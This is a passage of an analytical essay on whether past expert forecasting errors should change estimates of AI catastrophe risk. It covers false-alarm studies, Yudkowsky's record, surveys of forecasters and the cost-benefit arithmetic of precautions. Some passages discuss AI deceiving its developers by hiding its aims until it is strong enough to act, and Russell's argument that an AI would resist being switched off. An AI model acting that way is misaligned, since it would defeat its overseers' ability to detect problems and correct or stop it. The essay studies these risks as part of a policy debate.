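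In the Minamata case, doctors also mistakenly dismissed a danger. They at first missed the harm to unborn children because they agreed that this form of mercury could not cross the placenta.

The agency's editors chose these stories because people had ignored the warnings, so the stories can't show how often warnings are true. The editors knew this, and while preparing an earlier volume they asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

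They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists had since become at least 67 percent confident that the activity did not pose it. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 against a blight that did little damage.

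Of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and 32 as undecided. In another 11, no government had acted. In 7, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for instance by considering one kind of cancer and ignoring others, and in 6, reducing one risk would have increased another.

Nearly a third of the 88 cases were real risks, which is striking because most of the cases came from four works by writers who were collecting health scares and overreactions. But the count of four false alarms is too low for comparison with LeCun's list, because it leaves out 11 alarms on which no government acted. Those include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which are false alarms in any ordinary sense. If all 11 were false, there would be 15 false alarms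 and 28 real risks, so false alarms would make up about 35 percent of the cases that Hansen and Tickner's categories come close to settling.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticized the earlier study on which the chapter rests. Cox thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea, but objected that the researchers called many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measured values, which would lead them to count some false alarms as real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they still conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count can't support that conclusion while 32 cases remain undecided.

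A less selective list gives a higher error rate. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 health warnings from public controversies that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled in the 1970s, and checked how they had held up a generation later. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 were valid and 13 were not. Lawless chose the controversies before anyone could know how many of the warnings would hold up, so this is the closest thing to a fair sample on either side of the argument. But the sample is small, and 13 false alarms in 31 warnings is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 59 percent.

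Mazur also looked for signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. True warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government agency or a campaign group, and they more often appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. How heavily people publicized a warning made no difference. These signs are only rough. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT was true, but it came from a writer outside any research institution, soon after other scares. The signs are also not much help in judging warnings about AI, because the people giving them include some of the field's most respected scientists as well as campaigners, and the news is full of AI.

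Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, forecasting researchers who think fear of climate change is another false alarm, got a very different result. For *The Global Warming Alarm*, they asked experts and searched the literature for similar past alarms, and received 71 suggestions. They kept the 26 that met three criteria: people had forecast that human effects on the environment would cause a human catastrophe; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast; and somebody had called for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate.

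| Count | Where the warnings came from | Warnings | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner | Mostly books about health scares and overreaction | 88 | 4 (5%) |
| Mazur, in Resources | Controversies chosen in the 1970s | 31 | 13 (42%) |
| *The Global Warming Alarm* | Suggested parallels to climate change | 26 | 26 (100%) |

Much of this wide range comes from differences in how writers score the alarms. In The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, Green calls the alarm about mercury in fish a bad one, pointing out that the Japanese eat a lot of fish and show no sign of mental harm. Hansen and Tickner class the same alarm as a real risk. Green also counts an alarm about a real problem as false if the remedy did much more harm than the problem. Mazur considers the 1959 American scare over weedkiller on cranberries false, while Hansen and Tickner leave it undecided. People who already think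 society worries too much, or too little, can apparently score the alarms in a way that gives the rate they expected.

Mazur's 42 percent is probably the most reliable of the three figures, and it falls within the wide range of estimates for dismissals. So there is no good evidence that warnings have a better or worse record than dismissals. These warnings also all concern things like chemicals, food and disease, so even a precise rate would be a poor guide to a warning about a threat to the whole human race.

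### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

A forecast that AI will almost certainly kill everyone is an expert's confident claim about a future technology, just as "moonshine" was. By 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly saying something close to this. The researcher Ben Garfinkel responded that year with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which reviews Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. Garfinkel takes AI risk very seriously and argues only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

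Two of his examples are predictions that have clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it would probably lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

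A third example is open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a deep insight and writing an AI that would then improve itself. When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of a hundred billion billion in little more than a week. Garfinkel thinks this prediction was very extreme and weakly argued. He adds that AI has advanced by using huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better.

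Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast and has long disowned everything he wrote in that period. They added that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess, with a range that ran to 2020. Some still expect progress to become very sudden, so they don't accept that he was wrong about the basement. One complained that anybody could write an equally damaging review of any other prominent figure by picking out the worst examples.

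From the start, Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked. In comments he later added to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he said he had been reading old documents to learn the history of the field and chose the cases that first came to mind. He had wanted to say that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but decided he couldn't show that the cases were representative. He also admitted that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

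This review is therefore handpicked, as a list of failed dismissals is, but that matters less here. Kokotajlo's point about small sets applies, because a person forms only a few beliefs strong enough to organize a career around, so even handpicked ones can be informative. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a large part of why Yudkowsky's institute was founded. He also rejects the comparison with a silly school essay, because very few twenty-year-olds conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone and then start an organization to prevent it. The nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles the current one about AI.

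The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the best reply. He argues that most people without a mixed record never made a big claim, and that for anyone who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thinks deferring to someone is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky has been better than almost anyone at identifying those ideas.

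Garfinkel answered that being original is not the same as being accurate. Few people in their community still doubted that the risk deserved attention, but they needed to know whether it was closer to 5 percent or 99 percent. Knowing who raised the risk early doesn't help much with that question, since one way to be early is to be more confident than the evidence allows. This seems right, and it doesn't refute Ngo's point. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but not to adopt his estimate of the risk.

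The comparison with Rutherford applies to confident warnings as well as confident dismissals. Someone who reads a great physicist's "never" as "probably not soon" should also read "we are all but certain to die" as something like "this could well happen". People who make only one of these corrections are using the history of failed forecasts to support a view they already had.

### Disasters that leave no one to record them

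Defenders of the warnings say the record of past warnings looks worse than it should, for reasons that don't apply to dismissals. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that collects replies to people who compare AI researchers to doomsday prophets, gives one such reason. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that all such predictions have failed, however dangerous the world has been.

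Suppose people had predicted that each of ten technologies would wipe out humanity. If each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, we had about a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten. If each had a 50 percent chance, we had about a 0.1 percent chance. Our survival is about 900 times more likely under the first hypothesis, which would normally be strong evidence for it. But anyone able to do this calculation has survived, whichever hypothesis is true. Correcting for that reduces the ratio to 1, so the ten failed predictions don't favor either hypothesis. Philosophers disagree about when this correction is legitimate.

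Nobody would be left to record a technology that killed everyone, so our survival may be weak evidence that new technologies are safe. Even if this argument is legitimate here, it can only remove a reason for thinking that we are safe, and doesn't supply a reason for thinking that we are in danger. It also applies only to disasters that kill everyone. If new technologies often came close to ending the human race, some of them should have killed a tenth or a half of it, and the survivors would have written about it. No technology has done that. This is evidence about technologies in general, though it won't persuade someone who thinks that AI is unlike the others and that a failure would be total.

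We can also reject most failed prophecies without statistics, by looking at how the prophet arrived at them. *Memetic Judo #1* notes that the great majority were religious, and a date derived from scripture can be dismissed on those grounds. Setting these aside leaves very few predictions from relevant experts that humanity would go extinct, too few to give a useful failure rate.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

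A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. *Memetic Judo #1* gives the ozone layer and nuclear war as examples, and argues that warnings backed by many leading experts have usually described real threats. The post acknowledges that it is a list from memory. The defence that people heeded a warning is also easy to abuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can use it.

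A fairly good test of a warning is to look at what happened before anyone acted, or in places where nobody did. Scientists had measured a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica before governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible, so that warning was true whatever happened next. The 1976 warning about swine flu fails the test. Twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill early that year with a strain resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. According to Hansen and Tickner, only 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so the vaccine can't be the reason there was no epidemic.

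Warnings about the "millennium bug" are harder to judge. People feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years repairing software, and very little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy or South Korea either, where people had done much less to prepare. This may be partly because those countries were running software that companies elsewhere had already fixed.

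Ehrlich's warning did not avert the famines he predicted. When he published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new high-yield wheat that did much to prevent them.

Dismissals can also affect whether they turn out to be right. Rutherford's may have spurred Szilard on, but others can help make themselves come true. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a pessimistic report on AI for a British research council, which then cut its funding for the field, probably slowing progress. If warnings tend to prevent what they predict and dismissals tend to delay what they rule out, both effects make skeptics look like better judges than they are. A raw count of who was right should therefore be adjusted slightly against skeptics, though nobody has measured by how much.

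### Where humility leads

Past errors by confident experts on both sides don't justify the common suggestion that everyone should move towards the middle, because the middle depends on which experts are counted. If one expert gives a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and another gives 99 percent, the average is 50 percent. Adding eight more experts who say 1 percent lowers the average to about 11 percent.

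When you learn that a source is unreliable, you should go back to what you would have thought without it. For an outsider, that is the estimate they held before hearing from either expert. The experts have to ask how much they trust their own argument and what they would believe if it were wrong. If each expert trusts their argument only halfway, their new estimate is halfway between their old one and what they would believe if the argument were wrong.

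| | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who said 99% | 49.6% | 54.5% | 74.5% |
| Expert who said 1% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| Outsider who trusts neither | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

With a fallback of 10 percent, which is Ord's figure for the chance of losing control of our future to AI this century, the pessimist's estimate falls by 44.5 points and the skeptic's rises by 4.5. Both are equally humble, but the pessimist started much further from the fallback. With a fallback of 0.1 percent, the same humility slightly lowers the skeptic's estimate.

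Nobody can work out which column to use from past mistakes alone. A skeptic may say that the fallback should be tiny because humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years and no technology has come close to killing them all. A pessimist may answer that none of those years included anything more intelligent than humans, and that nobody should start out confident of controlling it. Both could agree about Rutherford, Ehrlich and coffee, correct their own overconfidence by the same amount, and still reach very different estimates.

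## Does being wrong about feasibility mean being wrong about danger?

Rutherford doubted that people would get power from atoms, and Kelvin doubted that they would fly in heavier-than-air machines. Neither claimed that the technology would be safe if it came, so its arrival doesn't show how well either man judged danger. A risk skeptic may fully expect AGI, so anyone who cites these mistakes against one must also assume that experts who misjudge whether a technology will work tend to misjudge how much harm it will do.

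Rutherford doubted that anyone would soon control atomic energy, but he also hoped that nobody would release it until mankind had learned to live in peace. On the broad reading of his words, he was wrong about feasibility but still right about the danger.

### Skeptics who expect powerful AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* shows that people can expect powerful AI without expecting disaster. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, tried to find out why they disagreed. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90 percent that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. But the skeptics gave only a 0.12 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by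 then, while the worried group gave 20 percent.

If such a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of powerful AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. That chance is about 0.13 percent for the skeptics and 23 percent for the worried group. Persuading the skeptics that powerful AI was certain would therefore have raised their overall estimate only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly about catastrophe, so the study can't show how common it is to expect powerful AI but doubt that it will cause a catastrophe. But the typical skeptic put in 80 hours, so people can hold both views after thinking hard.

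Several critics of AI doom in 2025 and 2026 hold similar views. Barnett and his co-founders want to automate work, which suggests they don't expect AI to stay weak. The blogger SE Gyges regards AI as a roughly normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are and perhaps more so. Gyges's *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026) rejects only the claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and the call for a ban based on that claim.

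*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can keep AI under control by fairly ordinary means and that its effects will probably take decades. But according to the forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan has described a not-too-distant future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. He doubts that AI will bring rapid change or catastrophe, but he doesn't clearly doubt its ability. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the opposite view on both danger and ability, as the title of his *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* shows.

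### Why they don't expect a catastrophe

Barnett and colleagues think training will give AI roughly the motives its developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which left humans with tastes that would have been hard to predict, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can work only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely come to agree.

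They also expect developers to correct mistakes as they go, as engineers did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there will be only one try, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill us would succeed. Barnett and colleagues doubt that AI will jump from harmless to unstoppable. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they say AI systems will pass through a similar stage in which people can see problems and fix them.

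That is a good reason to expect warnings, but a weaker one if a system can hide its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider it an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect whatever a hostile AI might attack. They add that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone wanted them "as quickly as possible" would never be given important decisions. This argument is convincing for a system that makes such obvious mistakes, but a deceptive system would pass the early tests.

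Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell disagree about the risk from AI. In a 2020 conversation for the Future of Life Institute, Pinker said they probably agreed that intelligence doesn't by itself give a system particular goals. He has argued that AI therefore won't want to depose its masters unless somebody gives it that aim. Russell argues that a machine with almost any aim will resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the aim once it is off. The arrival of AGI wouldn't by itself show who was right, because they disagree about how it would behave.

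Some reasons for doubting catastrophe are still claims about feasibility. The skeptics in the 2023 study thought that killing every human might remain difficult even for advanced AI. They also expected AI far beyond human ability to take a long time to arrive. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Gyges argues that an AI can't suddenly improve itself in somebody's basement, because current systems need too much electricity and computing power. Like Rutherford's remark about proton beams, this could be correct about present methods and wrong about later ones. Gyges admits this and calls energy efficiency the one shaky point in the case.

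Past mistaken dismissals count a little against claims that a technology isn't feasible. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several such claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. It also disputes their claim that controlling AI is enough, even without giving it the right aims, but the history of flight and fission doesn't help settle that question.

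The lesson about human ingenuity can even favor the risk skeptics, because a method for making superintelligence safe would be a technology too. Someone who thinks it foolish to predict that AI developers will fail should be at least a little reluctant to predict that safety researchers will. Yudkowsky and Soares confidently dismiss the prospect of success, writing that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". But the researcher Beren Millidge, whom Gyges quotes, thinks ordinary research has a good chance of solving the problem for systems like today's within ten years.

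### From capability to risk

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides the usual argument for catastrophe into three links: an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, then superintelligence, then lethal aims. He checks each one against the evidence of 2023 to 2025. To see what an error about feasibility does, two steps are enough:

> chance of catastrophe = chance of very capable AI × chance of catastrophe if it comes

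Suppose a skeptic gives very capable AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by some date, and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1.5 percent. Because of the mathematical proofs of 2026, the skeptic then raises the first figure to 60 percent.

| | Very capable AI | Catastrophe if it comes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skeptic at first | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
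| After the proofs | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| If AI were certain to arrive | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| After the proofs, with less time to prepare | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Someone who expects control to fail half the time | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The risk doubles, which matters. But correcting the skeptic's error about AI's progress can't by itself raise the total above 5 percent, no matter how large the error was. The total can rise from 3 percent to 30 only if the skeptic changes their mind about motives and control.

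But the 5 percent might rise to 10 percent if AI comes sooner than the skeptic expected, because people will have less time to make it safe. It might also rise if AI turns out to be more capable than the skeptic pictured. So an error about feasibility can count against someone's judgement of danger when that judgement depended on AI arriving late or being limited. This objection doesn't apply to Barnett, who expected capable AI all along. The results of the 2022 tournament also didn't show that the people who forecast AI best were more worried about catastrophe than the rest.

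### Fission, flight and the size of the harm

Szilard foresaw both nuclear weapons and their danger, and in early 1939 he asked physicists to keep their results secret. The Wright brothers were right about the aeroplane's feasibility but wrong about its danger. Orville wrote in 1917 that they had expected it to make further wars practically impossible, but air forces went on to bomb cities.

Airplanes and nuclear weapons endanger people on very different scales. A plane crash usually kills only the people on board, and investigators can learn from the wreckage, while a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions. A physicist who dismissed both technologies as infeasible in 1900 would have made much the same mistake twice, so the mistake itself doesn't show which technology is more dangerous.

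The dangers of fission have also depended on how it was used. Narayanan and Kapoor compare accidents with ordinary AI products to accidents at nuclear power stations. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, where an accident mostly hurts the country where it happens. The comparison is fair for accidents, but their essay excludes military AI, and the greatest danger from fission was military.

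A better example to use against a risk skeptic is Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb the United States tested on Bikini Atoll in 1954. As Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The excess was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had no doubt that such bombs could work, but they badly underestimated what this one would do. This single case shows only that experts can make such mistakes. It was picked because it went wrong, and past false alarms are just as easy to find.

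### When does a precaution pay?

The precautionary version of the argument doesn't need experts to be usually wrong about danger. In Ord's wording, which *Failures in technology forecasting* quotes, a scientist's confident denial isn't reliable enough for us to "bet our lives" on it. Whether to pay for a particular precaution depends on more than that:

> a precaution pays if probability × loss × share of the risk removed is greater than its cost

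Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a research programme that uses 2 units of resources would remove a tenth of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the programme prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1 unit, which is less than it uses. At 3 percent it prevents an expected loss of 3 units and is worth having, and the break-even point is 2 percent.

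The skeptic who moved from 1.5 to 3 percent has crossed that point. Learning that AI is nearer than they thought can therefore give someone a good reason to start preparing, even if they think it no more dangerous than before. Rutherford's story is probably most useful against people who saw no need to prepare because they considered AGI impossible or very distant.

Experts' denials of a danger can still change whether the programme is worthwhile. Suppose you put the chance that the danger is real at 3 percent, and experts deny 90 percent of the dangers that aren't real. If they also deny 80 percent of the real ones, a denial lowers your estimate to 2.7 percent, and the programme is still worthwhile. If they deny only 30 percent of the real ones, your estimate falls to 1 percent, and the programme is no longer worthwhile. Nobody has measured these rates for catastrophes, so a defender of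 precaution can't simply assume that experts deny real dangers as often as 80 percent of the time.

Whether the rule justifies a precaution also depends on the precaution's cost. A long ban on advanced AI that halved the risk at a cost of 50 would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were above 10 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 3 percent could accept Ord's sentence, fund the research, and reject the global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

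### Two asteroids

Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars suggests a simpler reason to wait, that the problem is far away. Russell replies that when to start depends on how long the preparation will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take to build. If the work took forty years, it would have to start by 2029. An expert who says "not for decades" may therefore be right about the date and still be wrong to advise waiting. Russell adds that Ng's comparison leaves out what people are already doing. He thinks AI research is more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

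Russell's asteroid is certain to hit, but Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk like this speculative, meaning that it may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They also classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, as a speculative risk.

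Waiting for better measurements is sensible if they will come while there is still time to act, but for AI they may not. In the 2023 study, the two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could narrow their disagreement. The answer to one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. After years of new evidence, the groups may still disagree nearly as much as before, and there would be less time to prepare.

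### Tiny chances and the victims of caution

Weighing a possible loss by its probability can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a trillion trillion future lives counts as losing a trillion lives, many times the number of people who have ever lived. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

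The objection works against anyone whose calculation depends on those future lives, but the rule works without them at the probabilities people actually give. If eight billion people would die, cutting even the skeptics' 0.12 percent risk by a tenth would save 960,000 lives on average. Some of the skeptics in the 2023 study found their own figures worryingly high, and one wrote that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a real 1 percent chance of billions of deaths would call for drastic measures, which is why they insist on asking where the 1 percent comes from.

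A harder objection is that people can also die because of precautions. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to start the worry about superintelligence, compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately then lengthens the average life if (1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

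That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. The model also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, yet hardly anyone would accept those deaths so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. It counts only people alive today. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers in a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and says that other important factors are missing.

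Bostrom's more detailed models often favor some delay, typically of no more than a few years, if safety research is making progress. A rough count of lives gives a similar result. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population, would die during a year's delay. Even if superintelligence could have prevented all of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.8 percentage points. The rule should count people who die during a delay as a harm of waiting, and those deaths make a long pause much harder to justify than a research programme.

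A precaution can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave defenders without tools that attackers could still build. If they are right, the share of the risk that the policy removes is negative, so a higher probability of catastrophe makes the policy look worse. Russell answers a different objection, that caution ignores AI's benefits, by pointing out that a serious accident can deprive people of a technology's benefits just as a restriction can. He notes that the nuclear industry added capacity from 1991 to 2010 at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl.

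### Where does the probability come from?

Showing that a dismissal is unreliable removes a reason for thinking the risk is low, but it doesn't supply a probability to put into the rule. When Rabi told Fermi that ten percent was not remote if we might die of it, he was using Fermi's own estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a usable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They argue in a 2024 essay that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory, and that AI catastrophe has neither. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. Under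 one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that he was worse than a perfect forecaster.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gives a good answer to people who conclude from such ignorance that we needn't worry. He is replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee AI's effects and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander asks what we would do if a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached the Earth. We would have no base rate for such visits, but we wouldn't conclude that the ship was safe. Choosing a convenient reference class doesn't solve the problem either. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, but by Alexander's count, each more intelligent human species has wiped out the one before it.

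Alexander's fallback argument is less convincing. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50 percent. But extinction, a lesser disaster and great prosperity can't each have a 50 percent chance, so we can't get a probability from ignorance about AI alone. Alexander has to support his own figure of 33 percent with arguments about AI, just as Cowen has to support his "distant possibility."

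Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that the risk is zero. They want governments to justify any restriction on people's freedom with reasons that skeptics could accept, and to prefer measures that help whichever side is right, such as whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more research on risks. These measures pass the cost rule at almost any probability, because they are fairly cheap and useful even if AI never threatens anyone's survival.

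This avoids the need to estimate the risk only for measures that both sides can support. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously favor releasing powerful models openly for now, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. A reader of their 2024 essay asked how they can be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader has a point, because a government has to either permit open release or restrict it, and justifying either choice requires some view of how likely a catastrophe is.

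The critical reply *AI is not normal technology* adds that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome. They could be right about that even if there is a serious chance of something much worse. A 3 percent risk of catastrophe is compatible with a median future in which AI spreads slowly and people stay in charge, and it is enough to justify the research programme but not the ban.
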